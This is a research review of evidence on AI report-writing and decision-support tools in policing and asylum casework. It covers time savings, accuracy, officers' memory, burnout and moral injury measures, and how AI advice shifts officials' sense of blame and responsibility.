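*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The two groups did not differ significantly in writing time across 755 reports. A second analysis, of 6,084 reports over a year, also found no significant difference.

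Reports in the AI group took about 30 minutes less on average, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% margin of error from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. Durations varied about eleven times as much as the researchers had expected, probably because the clock kept running when an officer left a report open to answer another call. When the slowest 5% of reports are excluded, the AI group was about three minutes slower, and a saving of more than four minutes looks unlikely. An analysis that kept every report but reduced the influence of extreme durations is compatible with anything from a 20% saving to a 20% increase. The trial therefore rules out the advertised 82% saving, but a modest saving remains possible.

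Barter, a lieutenant in the department, thinks checking and correcting drafts took up the time officers had saved. Officers also still had to enter every witness and piece of property into separate fields, which Draft One could not do. The 2024 version ran on GPT-4, and a newer model would probably write a better draft, but the data entry would take just as long.

Most other evidence of time savings is self-reported. In Axon's own evaluation, *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), officers estimated that the tool saved them 22 minutes a report, or 42% of the usual writing time. Axon has since told Proof News that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, which is also 22 minutes each.

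The RCMP (2026), Canada's federal police, also cites early feedback that the tool could save time on every shift. Its pilot in British Columbia ran from August 2025 to January 2026. The 380 potential users wrote about 800 reports with the tool, according to CTV News' *AI is imperfect*, or roughly two each in half a year, so few can have used it routinely. In England, Humberside Police estimated that an assistant called Cecil could save 23,000 officer hours a year, which is a projection for the whole force, according to Think Digital Partners' *AI assistant Cecil could save police 23,000 hours a year, trial finds* (2025).

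Anchorage's police tried Draft One for three months and decided against adopting it because they did not find the significant savings they had hoped for (Alaska Public Media, *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*, 2024). In December 2026, the criminologists Fradella and White still summarised the research as showing no time saved (*AI is writing police reports*, 2026).

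### Why the work can feel faster

After the Manchester trial, 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said it had saved them time. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, found that users rated its effect on speed no higher, on average, than colleagues who had not used it. Much of the favourable opinion may therefore have come from expectation rather than experience. Barter's explanation is that officers have to think less, which "feels like time savings". If he is right, the tool helped officers even if it saved them no time.

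Researchers could test this with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at the American space agency in the 1980s. It measures how demanding a task felt to the person who did it. Immediately after the task, that person gives six ratings from 0 to 100, for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. They then go through the 15 possible pairs of these factors and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. If *r* is the rating of a factor and *w* the number of times they picked it, then

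workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take a plain average of the six ratings. Either way, the total may not show a change in the work. For example, if an AI draft lowers an officer's mental demand from 70 to 40 but raises her frustration from 20 to 50 because she keeps correcting the same mistake, her plain average stays the same, although the job feels quite different.

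The index is also a limited measure of a whole day's workload, since each report can become easier while the number of reports grows. It does not measure distress, so an officer could give a low score to an easy task that upset her badly. Adams and colleagues measured only the time officers took, so they did not test Barter's explanation.

### Faster drafts and longer shifts in Hertfordshire

In Hertfordshire, officers interview some victims of domestic abuse by video call, and a tool called ADA then drafts the witness statement from the audio in two or three minutes. Most of the users interviewed for *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) said that ADA had sped up the preparation of statements, but the force's own data showed that calls and paperwork both took longer with it. When an incident led to an investigation,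 the call took six minutes longer and the paperwork 48. For other incidents, the increases were two and 12 minutes. Across all incidents, ADA added an average of 18.5 minutes each, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift.

These figures are for an early version that its users were still helping to develop, and they don't come from a randomised trial. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird suggest that the calls may have been longer because officers were questioning victims more carefully. One officer with dyslexia reported a "huge" time saving, whereas officers who already wrote well tended to spend longer correcting the draft. ADA performed worst on complicated cases, where it confused people, places and the order of events.

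The tool made part of the job easier. Officers who no longer had to type notes said they could look at the victim and think about their next question. But checking the draft afterwards took effort. ADA's drafts contained invented details, such as a suspect's "stocky build". In one comparison, the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand in the officer's statement, but took it and ended the call in the AI version.

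Some of the extra work also fell to other people, so a force that timed only the drafting would miss it. If a case goes to court, the police have to tell prosecutors about each version of the transcript and statement. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect this to add at least three documents. They also heard that colleagues had begun to check the statements a second time before passing them on.

Doctors do comparable work when they write up consultations. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, quotes a research summary by Adams that describes a 2026 study of AI note-taking. In the study, AI note-taking saved doctors about 13 minutes per eight scheduled hours with patients but did not reduce their after-hours work.

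### Accuracy and memory

Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of police reports without knowing which ones officers had written with Axon's AI drafting tool. The experts rated the AI-assisted reports higher for terminology and coherence and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but they did not rate accuracy.

Adams and other researchers did ask about accuracy in a later blind experiment. They gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 sergeants and more senior officers, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. The reviewers could not tell which reports involved AI, but they rated those as less accurate (p = 0.038), a difference that would move an average report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. Because they rated several qualities, a single result of this strength could be due to chance, and the ratings do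 not measure actual errors. The reviewers also rated the AI reports as less complete, which is plausible because the tool works from a transcript and misses whatever nobody said aloud. Even so, they approved about 22% of reports both with and without AI. By contrast, supervisors in Boehme and colleagues' survey had noticed an improvement in quality.

If an officer misses an error when reviewing an AI-generated report, the error may also change what the officer remembers. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it. Those whose report contained errors remembered the incident less accurately, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors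 or watching body-camera footage largely prevented this. But the participants had only read about the incident, and someone who was there may be harder to mislead.

Chatbots may also affect witnesses' memories and judgments. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) cite a simulation in which witnesses interviewed by a generative chatbot reported more false memories than a control group. In their own experiment, 28 people watched a 36-second video of a robbery and wrote statements with help from GPT. Those who used the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly than those whose version followed an eyewitness interview protocol. Everyone had AI help, so the experiment cannot show how either group would have judged him without it.

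Officers might also remember less because they write less. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams and the former deputy police chief Christian Quinn argue that writing a report fixes an incident in memory better than reading one. Quinn's worst case is an officer who testifies a year later that the AI wrote the report and he only signed it. Adams recommends that officers make their own notes or outline first and edit every sentence of the AI's draft. Both men were police officers, but here they offer professional judgment, not data on officers' recall.

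### Sorting images of child abuse

An investigator who examines a suspect's computer may have to look through tens of thousands of pictures to find and classify those that show abuse. Software can reduce the number she has to view. One kind calculates a digital fingerprint, or *hash*, for each file and compares it with the hashes of images that police have already classified, so nobody has to open the same picture again. Another kind, an image classifier, estimates how likely an unfamiliar picture is to show abuse and puts the most likely ones first. Unlike hash matching, classifiers can find new material, but they make mistakes, so an investigator still has to check the pictures.

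In a hypothetical case, a computer holds 10,000 abuse images and software recognises 9,000 of them, so the investigator has 90% fewer to view. But the remaining 1,000 are new to the police, and she has to study them closely because a school uniform or the view from a window might help to identify a child who is still in danger. Her distress may therefore fall by much less than 90%. If her unit uses the time saved to examine more computers, she may end up viewing as many new images each week as she used to view in total.

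To find out whether sorting protects investigators, researchers would have to count the images each investigator views per week, not just per case, and measure trauma symptoms. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation AI digital investigation tools* covers a wider range of software, most of which processes and organises data. The College, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says such tools could improve officers' wellbeing. But it describes the forces' own evaluations mainly in terms of productivity, time and cost, and asks for more robust studies. Time savings are not evidence that officers have fewer symptoms, although it is reasonable to expect fewer symptoms if they see fewer images.

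### The same hours with more cases

Automation can also add work or make the remaining work harder. Face-recognition cameras, for example, produce false alerts that officers then have to dismiss. When software takes over the easy files, as in Canada's visitor-visa system, officers can appear to slow down. Suppose eight of every ten files take 15 minutes and the other two take an hour, an average of 24 minutes. Once software handles the eight, the average rises to an hour although nobody has slowed down. A manager who still expects a file every 24 minutes may think the staff have become lazy.

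Extra work can similarly use up the time a tool saves. For example, an officer might handle six cases a day at 80 minutes each. A new tool saves her 20 minutes a case, or two hours a day, and her managers give her a difficult extra case that takes two hours. If each ordinary case includes ten minutes of distressing testimony or images, which the tool does not shorten, and the difficult one includes 20, her daily exposure rises from 60 minutes to 80.

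| | Before the tool | With the tool | With the extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Cases decided | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Minutes of distressing material | 60 | 60 | 80 |

She works the same hours as before, but makes one more decision and spends a third more time on distressing material. She might truthfully tell a researcher that the tool saves time and makes each ordinary case less tiring. Her managers would see from their figures that she handled 17% more cases in the same hours, but not that she spent an extra 20 minutes on distressing material.

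Walley and Glasspoole-Bird warn of such "work intensification" if officers have to produce statements quickly and move straight on to the next call. One Hertfordshire officer thought he could handle more cases with ADA, but only up to a point, because of the emotional strain of dealing with domestic abuse all day. Managers could instead leave the two hours free for checking drafts, or for a break after a bad interview. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* guidance advises forces to track how they use the hours AI saves, because this is "key to securing future investment in innovation".

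## Surveys and interviews on burnout, trauma and moral injury

American immigration judges reported exhaustion and disturbed sleep years before language models were available to them. Researchers have measured these problems among judges, lawyers and police officers, but most of what they know about caseworkers and border guards comes from interviews.

### Four questionnaires

| Questionnaire | Content | What a high score means |
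|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen Burnout Inventory | 19 questions about exhaustion in general, from work and from dealing with clients | Frequent exhaustion |
| Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale | 17 statements about unwanted memories, avoidance and being on edge, rated from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often") | Frequent trauma symptoms after contact with traumatised people |
| Moral Injury Events Scale | Nine statements about witnessing wrongs, committing them and suffering betrayal, rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree") | Exposure to events that violate one's values, and distress about them |
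| Moral Injury Outcome Scale | 14 statements about shame and lost trust after such an event, rated from 0 to 4 | Strong reactions that persist after the event |

Each answer on the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory scores 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and researchers average the scores. Someone who answers "sometimes" to everything scores 50. The "clients" in its questions can be whoever the respondent deals with, such as asylum seekers.

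The two moral injury scales can give different results for the same people. Suppose two police officers have each arrested an innocent man. One apologised to him and is no longer troubled by it, while the other still avoids his colleagues out of shame. Both would agree that they had acted against their own values, so their scores on the Events Scale would be fairly close, although they would differ on its statements about feeling troubled. Their scores would differ clearly on the Outcome Scale, which an international group led by the psychologist Brett Litz developed later.

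### Judges and lawyers who hear asylum claims

American immigration judges decide asylum claims and deportation cases, so they are decision-makers in the sense used here. Lustig, Delucchi and colleagues (2008), in *Burnout and Stress Among United States Immigration Judges*, invited all 212 of them to take an online survey in the summer of 2007, and 96 (45.3%) replied. Their average scores on the Copenhagen inventory were:

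| Type of burnout | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 65.4 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Work-related | 66.0 | 47.9 | 55.6 |
| Client-related | 47.4 | 39.1 | 42.6 |

An average of 56 is a little above "sometimes" and higher than the averages of 26.4 to 44.7 that an earlier study with the same questionnaire found for prison wardens, midwives, social workers, hospital doctors and home helps. The judges' trauma symptoms were milder, averaging 2.0 for intrusive memories, 2.3 for avoidance and 2.4 for being on edge, all between "rarely" and "occasionally". About a quarter, though, had trouble sleeping often or very often.

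The judges in the study by Lustig and colleagues were less worn out by asylum seekers than by their work as a whole. This suggests that the conditions of the job contributed more to burnout than the asylum seekers' stories, which the researchers had expected to be the main cause. The judges' average score for client-related burnout was barely higher than that of prison wardens; a presentation by Harris (2021) gives the wardens' average as 41.2. In written comments, judges complained of too little time to prepare, too few law clerks and official goals for completing cases. One compared the court to "a factory assembly line". If the judges' experience is typical, a tool that spares officials some distressing reading would not address the larger cause of their exhaustion, and higher targets could make it worse.

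More than half of the judges did not reply to the survey. Burned-out judges may have been more likely to take part, or too tired to reply, and Lustig and colleagues could not tell which. Two of the authors were judges representing the profession's union, which sent out the reminders and had an interest in smaller caseloads. The survey did not measure AI use, and its figures are 19 years old.

Women scored much higher than men on personal and work-related burnout, and neither age nor working conditions explained the gap. Lustig and colleagues suggest that women may have more to do at home or be more willing to admit to distress. If the second explanation is right, a unit where staff talk openly about stress could also look less healthy than one where they hide it.

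Some judges told the researchers that they would have scored higher if the questions about clients had covered everyone in their courtrooms, not just asylum seekers. They found it stressful to order the deportation of people they thought deserved to stay when the law gave them no way to help. Neither questionnaire measured this kind of stress, which is called moral distress.

Nobody has linked the judges' scores to their decisions. Lustig said in UCSF's *Stress and burnout found among nation's immigration judges* (2009) that stressed judges might grant asylum more readily or become numb to genuine accounts of persecution. These two effects could cancel out, so stress could affect decisions without changing a court's overall grant rate.

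Lawyers who represent asylum seekers hear the same stories. Harris and Mellinger (2021), in *Asylum Attorney Burnout and Secondary Trauma*, surveyed more than 700 of them in the United States in 2020, using the same two questionnaires as the judges' study. According to Harris, the lawyers averaged 44.75 for client-related burnout, slightly above the judges. Women and non-white lawyers scored higher for burnout and trauma symptoms, and older lawyers reported less stress. The lawyers are at best a comparison group for officials, because they don't decide the cases, though they may lose sleep over a client whom the court sends back.

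O'Driscoll, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Mental health effects of working as a legal professional*, searched for all studies of people working in asylum law up to August 2023 and found only 11, six of which used only interviews or similar material. The studies reported burnout, depression, anxiety and trauma symptoms, but their measures varied too much to give a single prevalence figure. Participants described emotional labour, detachment, a belief that emotions and law do not mix, and the strain of "working in a broken system". The review covers the effects of the legal work, not of AI, and O'Driscoll and colleagues call the evidence limited and methodologically flawed.

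### Caseworkers, visa officers and border guards

It is hard to find surveys that used these scales with asylum caseworkers, visa officers or border guards in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands or the Nordic countries. The British inspectors' survey of asylum caseworkers did not use any of them. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) recognises that the job can be a strain. Its guidance, *The Job of the Case Officer* (2024), has sections on case officers' dilemmas and wellbeing but does not measure how many officers are affected.

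The most closely related large survey covers aid workers. In 2014 UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, assessed its staff's risk of anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress, secondary stress and burnout, and 2,431 people, or 21% of its workforce, replied. Aid workers may live in the country where the violence is happening, whereas caseworkers read about it in an office but may have to refuse the person who has just described it. These differences don't show which group suffers more, so figures for one group cannot be applied to the other.

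Visa officers are the least studied of the three groups. Many decide from documents and may never meet the applicant, so their work probably involves less trauma and more monotony than asylum work, though this is only a guess based on the nature of the job.

### Moral injury in an American police force

For a master's thesis, *Moral Injury And Its Connection To Compassion Fatigue, Compassion Satisfaction, And Burnout*, Floyd (2024) surveyed evening-shift patrol officers in Atlanta. The research team handed out 94 questionnaires at roll calls in December 2023 and February 2024. Officers returned 75 (80%), of which 74 were usable. On the Moral Injury Events Scale, which Floyd reworded slightly for police, 69% of the officers scored low, 31% scored moderate and none scored high. The survey had no questions about AI.

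These percentages are rough. Even if the 74 officers had been a random sample of the force, the true share with moderate scores could be anywhere from about 21% to 42%, and the sample was not random, because it included only officers who were at roll call and willing to take part. Floyd also reports a highest score of 48 out of a possible 54 but places no one in the high group, so either the threshold for that group is very high or the count of zero is a mistake.

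The individual answers are more informative than the totals. Sixty-one percent of the officers moderately or strongly agreed that they see things that are morally wrong. This is unsurprising, since officers respond to robberies and beatings, and it may have nothing to do with their own conduct or their employer's. The 23.5% who said they had acted against their own moral code are closer to what most people would understand by moral injury, though the statement could cover anything from shouting at a drunk person to lying in court.

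Floyd measured secondary traumatic stress and burnout with another questionnaire, the Professional Quality of Life Scale. Three-quarters of the officers had low secondary traumatic stress, and only one had a high score. Officers with higher moral injury scores tended to have more trauma symptoms (a correlation of 0.50). Because they answered everything in one sitting, it is unclear whether moral conflict had made them more vulnerable to trauma or whether traumatised officers remember more of their work as wrong. Burnout was also linked to trauma symptoms, and moral injury and burnout together accounted for 46% of the variation in those symptoms.

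Police may understate their symptoms. Floyd cites a 2019 review that found mostly low to moderate secondary traumatic stress in emergency workers, but suggested that many may hide it for fear of losing their jobs. Her respondents filled in their forms among colleagues, at sessions their commanders had approved.

She also describes a rare longitudinal study, in which Craun and colleagues surveyed the same deputy US marshals in three waves. Most of the marshals investigated sex offences. Across the waves, 26.9% reported moderate to severe secondary traumatic stress, and few moved between levels of severity. If symptoms last that long, a survey taken a few months after a new tool is introduced will mostly measure the effects of earlier years.

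### Officers who enforced policies they thought wrong

Interviews with American asylum officers during Donald Trump's first term show what the conflict was about, which surveys seldom do. These officers work for US Citizenship and Immigration Services, whose role became more restrictive after Trump took office.

In 2018 a serving officer gave an anonymous interview to the reporter Seth Freed Wessler, published on the Type Investigations website. The officer had interviewed detained mothers whose children the government had taken at the border. When they asked where their children were, the officer had orders not to tell them and could only give them a phone number that reportedly did not always work. "When I say I'm complicit, this is what I mean," the officer said. Supervisors were also sending back decisions to grant asylum that the officer was sure were right. Other staff told Wessler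 that they had received no order to withhold the children's whereabouts, so some officers may have been put in this position because of how one manager read a confused policy.

The following year the government began sending asylum seekers back to Mexico to wait for their hearings. *Asylum Officers Mere Pawns in Trump's Deadly Border Game* (Lind, 2019) describes an officer who interviewed a man under the new rules and believed criminals in Mexico might murder him. The rules gave the officer no chance to argue that the man should stay in the United States. Back at the hotel, the officer took a very hot shower to wash off the feeling of being manipulated. Officially, officers and their supervisors decided who was in too much danger to go back. According to ILCM's *Civil servants say they are being used as pawns*, officers said they had much less power than that, and one called the interviews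 "pro forma".

These are clear cases of moral distress. Whether the officers suffered moral injury is less certain, because the reporters spoke to them while the events were still going on and could not know whether the feelings would last. None of the accounts concerned AI, and all came from people who were upset enough to talk to the press. Colleagues who agreed with the policies or were indifferent to them had less reason to contact a journalist, so the interviews cannot show how common such feelings were.

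### Distance, rules, discretion and resignation

Officials who face this kind of conflict for years find ways to cope, and some of these affect the people whose cases they decide.

Many officials keep their distance from the people whose cases they handle. For *The creativity of coping*, Borrelli and Lindberg (2018) observed and interviewed migration officials in several European countries. They describe indifference, avoidance of blame and dehumanisation of migrants, along with more inventive and sometimes eccentric ways of coping. *Non-clinicians' judgments about asylum seekers' mental health* cites a Canadian study in which refugee tribunal members protected themselves from traumatic testimony by avoiding, denying or trivialising it, and made worse decisions as a result. *Care, Violence, and the American Dream*, a thesis based on interviews with people who work in American immigration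 detention, reports that those who numbed themselves gave detainees less care, while those who did not went through burnout and trauma.

Other officials hold on to the rules. *The Role of Strategic Ambiguity in Moral Injury* draws on interviews with Dutch border guards who were given deliberately vague instructions during the European migration crisis. Some guards redefined the job as a clear-cut duty and stopped asking whether it was right. Others did what they felt they owed the people in front of them. The article argues that both responses can lead to moral injury, since a guard who kept to his duty may later regret what he ignored, and one who followed his conscience had to violate another commitment. Rules do offer protection in the meantime. "They protect you," says an officer quoted in *A Contextual Model of Moral Injury* (2025), a Dutch study of soldiers and police.

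Using discretion quietly lets an official stay in the job without giving up her own judgment. When the US attorney general restricted asylum for victims of domestic and gang violence in June 2018, the officer Wessler interviewed at first wanted to resign. After reading the ruling, the officer saw "a little bit of wiggle room" and decided to use it. A former colleague had been told to reconsider a grant of asylum and could not bear to reverse it.

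But discretion does not always work in applicants' favour. *The Moral Worlds of Migration Policing* finds punitive as well as compassionate motives among officers who enforce immigration law. Even well-meant discretion can be uneven. Talia Shiff interviewed 43 American asylum officers who had hoped for meaningful encounters but found the work routine and emotionally detached. They looked for claims that moved or interested them and valued those claims more highly, often regardless of their legal merit. An applicant who describes terrible events in a flat voice may therefore lose out to one who describes them well. Future research could test whether machine-written summaries, which remove differences in how applicants tell their stories, reduce this unfairness or only make officers more bored.

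Colleagues influence which of these paths an official takes. *Asylum Decision-Making Under Trump* (2026) draws on interviews with asylum officers who thought the new policies betrayed their mission. How they reconciled their work with their values depended heavily on whether they could share their sense of crisis with peers and hope together for a return to what they believed in. Officials who decide cases alone at home have less chance to do this.

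Surveys of serving staff miss officials who resigned because they could not bear the work, so measured moral injury in an office could fall simply because the most troubled staff have left. High turnover, as among British caseworkers, worsens this bias. The studies of judges and Atlanta police officers covered only people still in post. Researchers would also have to contact former staff to avoid this bias.

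### An event, a set of symptoms or a political judgment

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term moral injury in 1994 for soldiers, and his account centred on betrayal by people in authority. Litz and colleagues developed the idea in 2009 and gave more weight to what soldiers had done themselves. Researchers have since applied it to doctors, police and social workers. In *Beyond right and wrong*, Vaknin and Ne'eman-Haviv (2025) write that moral injury has gained recognition as a clinical syndrome, but that there is still no consensus on its nature or consequences.

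Estimates of how common moral injury is depend on which definition is used. If exposure to an event is enough, moral injury is widespread among police, since most of the Atlanta officers see things they consider wrong. If the definition requires lasting symptoms, far fewer people have it, and the Events Scale is the wrong instrument for finding them. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from papers that measure exposure to events but discuss lasting symptoms.

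Treating moral injury as a set of symptoms lets employers count cases and therapists try to help. But the asylum officer who felt complicit in separating families was not obviously mistaken, and therapy that eased the guilt might also make it easier to keep doing the work. Molendijk, Verkoren and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual dimensions of moral injury*, therefore argue for looking beyond the individual to the social and political setting.

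*A Contextual Model of Moral Injury* takes up that argument using more than 170 interviews and 250 hours of observation among Dutch soldiers and police, including military police who escort people on forced returns. Few interviewees described a plain violation of their values. More often they had been caught between two things they believed in, and sometimes the way the organisation treated them afterwards hurt most. Police and armed forces present themselves as a family, but people who fall ill have to prove it through a bureaucratic process. Some of the remedies made things worse. One interviewee said that after the ethics training and codes of conduct, he faced the same situations but felt more responsible for them. A third of the interviewees had serious, lasting difficulties, but the researchers had sought out people in distress, so this is not an estimate of how common moral injury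 is.

The political reading raises the question of whose morals count. Suppose a government tightens its asylum rules and a caseworker feels guilty about the people she now has to refuse. The next government relaxes the rules, and her colleague feels guilty about letting in people he considers dangerous. Both could get the same score on either scale. The score is evidence of how they feel, but it does not prove that a policy is wrong or show that anyone needs treatment. An official who does something cruel and is not troubled by it may get the lowest possible score on both scales.

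Employers also have a stake in this dispute. In *Managing moral distress*, Altermark (2025) examines how the Swedish Social Insurance Agency reorganised casework between 2015 and 2020, after the government had told it to cut costs. Distressed caseworkers can slow down such cuts, so an agency may want to reduce their distress without changing what distresses them. Altermark calls this "the suppression of employee conscience" in the subtitle. Benefits caseworkers are comparable to asylum caseworkers because both apply political decisions to individual people. If moral distress falls after a reorganisation or the introduction of a new computer system, the work might have become fairer, or staff might have stopped noticing when it is unfair.

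### Before and after an AI tool

No published study appears to have measured moral injury in asylum, visa, border or police officials before and after an AI tool was introduced. The Dutch interviews included military personnel who work with drones and AI, and some of them felt uneasy about depending on systems whose workings they could not see. However, the researchers did not compare the same people with and without the technology.

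The closest survey evidence concerns burnout among civil servants in general. In *Exploring the delicate relation between technological innovations and work quality* (2025), civil servants who thought that new technology had increased their workload reported more symptoms of burnout. Those who thought that their tasks had become more varied reported fewer symptoms and felt more secure and engaged in their jobs. People who are already exhausted may be quicker to say that their workload has grown, so burnout could partly explain the link. If these findings hold for visa officers, software that takes over the easy files could harm them by leaving them with harder cases and less variety.

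## Whether computer advice changes guilt and responsibility

Computer advice may relieve officials of guilt, because an official who refuses an asylum claim on a program's advice can tell herself that the decision was partly the program's. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a theoretical paper from 2026, warns that people may excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided".

The opposite prediction is that advice harms officials who must sign a result they cannot check or change. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner point out in *Computer Says No* (2021) that employees usually stay responsible for their decisions after their employer introduces a system that gives such advice. They often had no say in this and only partly understand the system, yet their employer expects them to decide faster.

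### Three routes to moral injury

In theory, computer advice could lead to moral injury in at least three ways.

Suppose an AI summary of an asylum interview leaves out the applicant's arrest. The caseworker doesn't notice and refuses the claim, and the police in his home country imprison him when he returns. A year later she hears about it, opens the transcript and finds the arrest on page 30. She decides that she should have seen it, and the guilt stays with her. She would not have felt this guilt if she had never heard what happened to him, and officials seldom hear what happens to the people they refuse.

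An official may also see a harmful pattern that she has no power to stop, even if her own decisions are correct. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish the "retail bias" of one official, which affects only the people he deals with, from the "wholesale bias" of a program, which affects everyone it assesses. A caseworker who notices that dialect software keeps assigning people from one region the wrong origin can disregard the software in her own cases, but she knows that her colleagues are accepting its results. If she reports the problem and nothing changes, her moral distress may turn into moral injury.

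Finally, an official may take the blame for an error that she had no real chance of preventing. Her employer may have chosen the program, told her it was reliable and set targets that left no time for checking, then disciplined her for accepting its output. She may feel strongly betrayed but not very guilty, since she did what her managers wanted.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the official who takes the blame to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

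One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. The operators did make a serious mistake, but the plant's designers had not given them the information they needed, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

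Elish also describes how autopilot certification rules can determine in advance who is at fault. In 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic. Under the certification rules, an autopilot that hands over control in time has worked correctly, so only the pilots could have failed. British ministers' statements that AI never makes asylum decisions and that caseworkers must read all the evidence have a similar effect, because they make the caseworker responsible for every wrong decision, however misleading the AI summary was. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability to lower-level staff.

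Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known of the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. A filmed wrongful arrest would fit this description better than a bad asylum summary that a judge discovers on appeal. Her cases show that operators can take too much of the blame, but they do not show how often this happens or what it does to operators' health.

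### Who people hold responsible after an error

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments on how people divide responsibility. Participants imagined a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team consisted of a human employee and either a second employee or an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the first employee's responsibility from 0 to 100, and in some versions they imagined being that employee.

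| Experiment | Whose responsibility | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Their own | 41 | 48 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another person's | 51 | 66 |
| 2, minor harm | Another person's | 54 | 65 |
| 3 (296 people) | Their own | 48 | 59 |
| 4 (601 people) | Their own | 45 | 56 |
| 4 | Another person's | 55 | 64 |

In every comparison, participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People thought the AI was tied to its instructions, so the human seemed to be the one who could have acted differently. Participants' ratings of other people's responsibility fit Elish's argument, and their ratings of their own responsibility count against the idea that a computer relieves guilt.

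But the participants were members of the public imagining a job in a bank, and they had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility. A caseworker facing a disciplinary hearing has a much better reason to blame the program. Nyilasy and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people readily blamed an algorithm, although most of those studies treated the algorithm as acting alone.

### Feeling in control of an action

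Psychologists distinguish responsibility for an outcome from the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an action. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* explains that the two can change separately. Researchers can measure responsibility by asking people to rate it. To measure agency indirectly, they have people perform an action that produces a sound a moment later and estimate the delay. People give shorter estimates when they acted freely, so longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of agency.

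In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, military and civilian participants either decided for themselves whether to give another person a painful shock or followed an experimenter's order. *Only giving orders?* used a similar method and found that receiving orders weakened the sense of agency. A recommendation is weaker than an order, but it may feel much the same to an official whose managers question every override.

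The experiment closest to police work used military cadets. According to its preprint, they played drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The published version, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), reports that cadets felt less responsible when they interacted with either of two AI systems, but that their implicit sense of agency increased in morally difficult situations. People may therefore say they feel less responsible while an indirect measure suggests they feel more in control. Neither measure shows whether they would feel guilty.

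The cadets' lower ratings may not contradict the bank experiments, because the comparisons were probably different. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the cadets' ratings were presumably lower than ratings for decisions made without an AI. An official might rate her responsibility at 80 when she decides alone, 60 with a computer's advice and 50 with a colleague's, which would fit both results. The participants in the bank experiments also already knew that something had gone wrong, whereas the cadets' ratings concerned the interaction itself.

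### Delegating dishonest acts

The best experimental support for the idea of relief comes from situations where people can gain by behaving badly. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. People cheated significantly more often when they could delegate the act to an AI, and most readily when they only had to state a goal, without spelling out the dishonest step. Nuwer (2025), in *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, notes that delegating to other people can also reduce guilt, because it spreads responsibility. Nils Köbis, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that interfaces should make it harder to "hide behind the machine".

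*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants divided money between themselves and someone else. Those who involved an AI gave away less, but they may have already wanted to keep more and used the AI as an excuse, so the result does not prove that the AI made them less generous. Participants who normally cared more about others were also more likely to involve it, presumably because an unfair split would otherwise have troubled them more. If officials are similar, the most conscientious caseworkers could be the most tempted to use a program to ease the burden of refusing someone.

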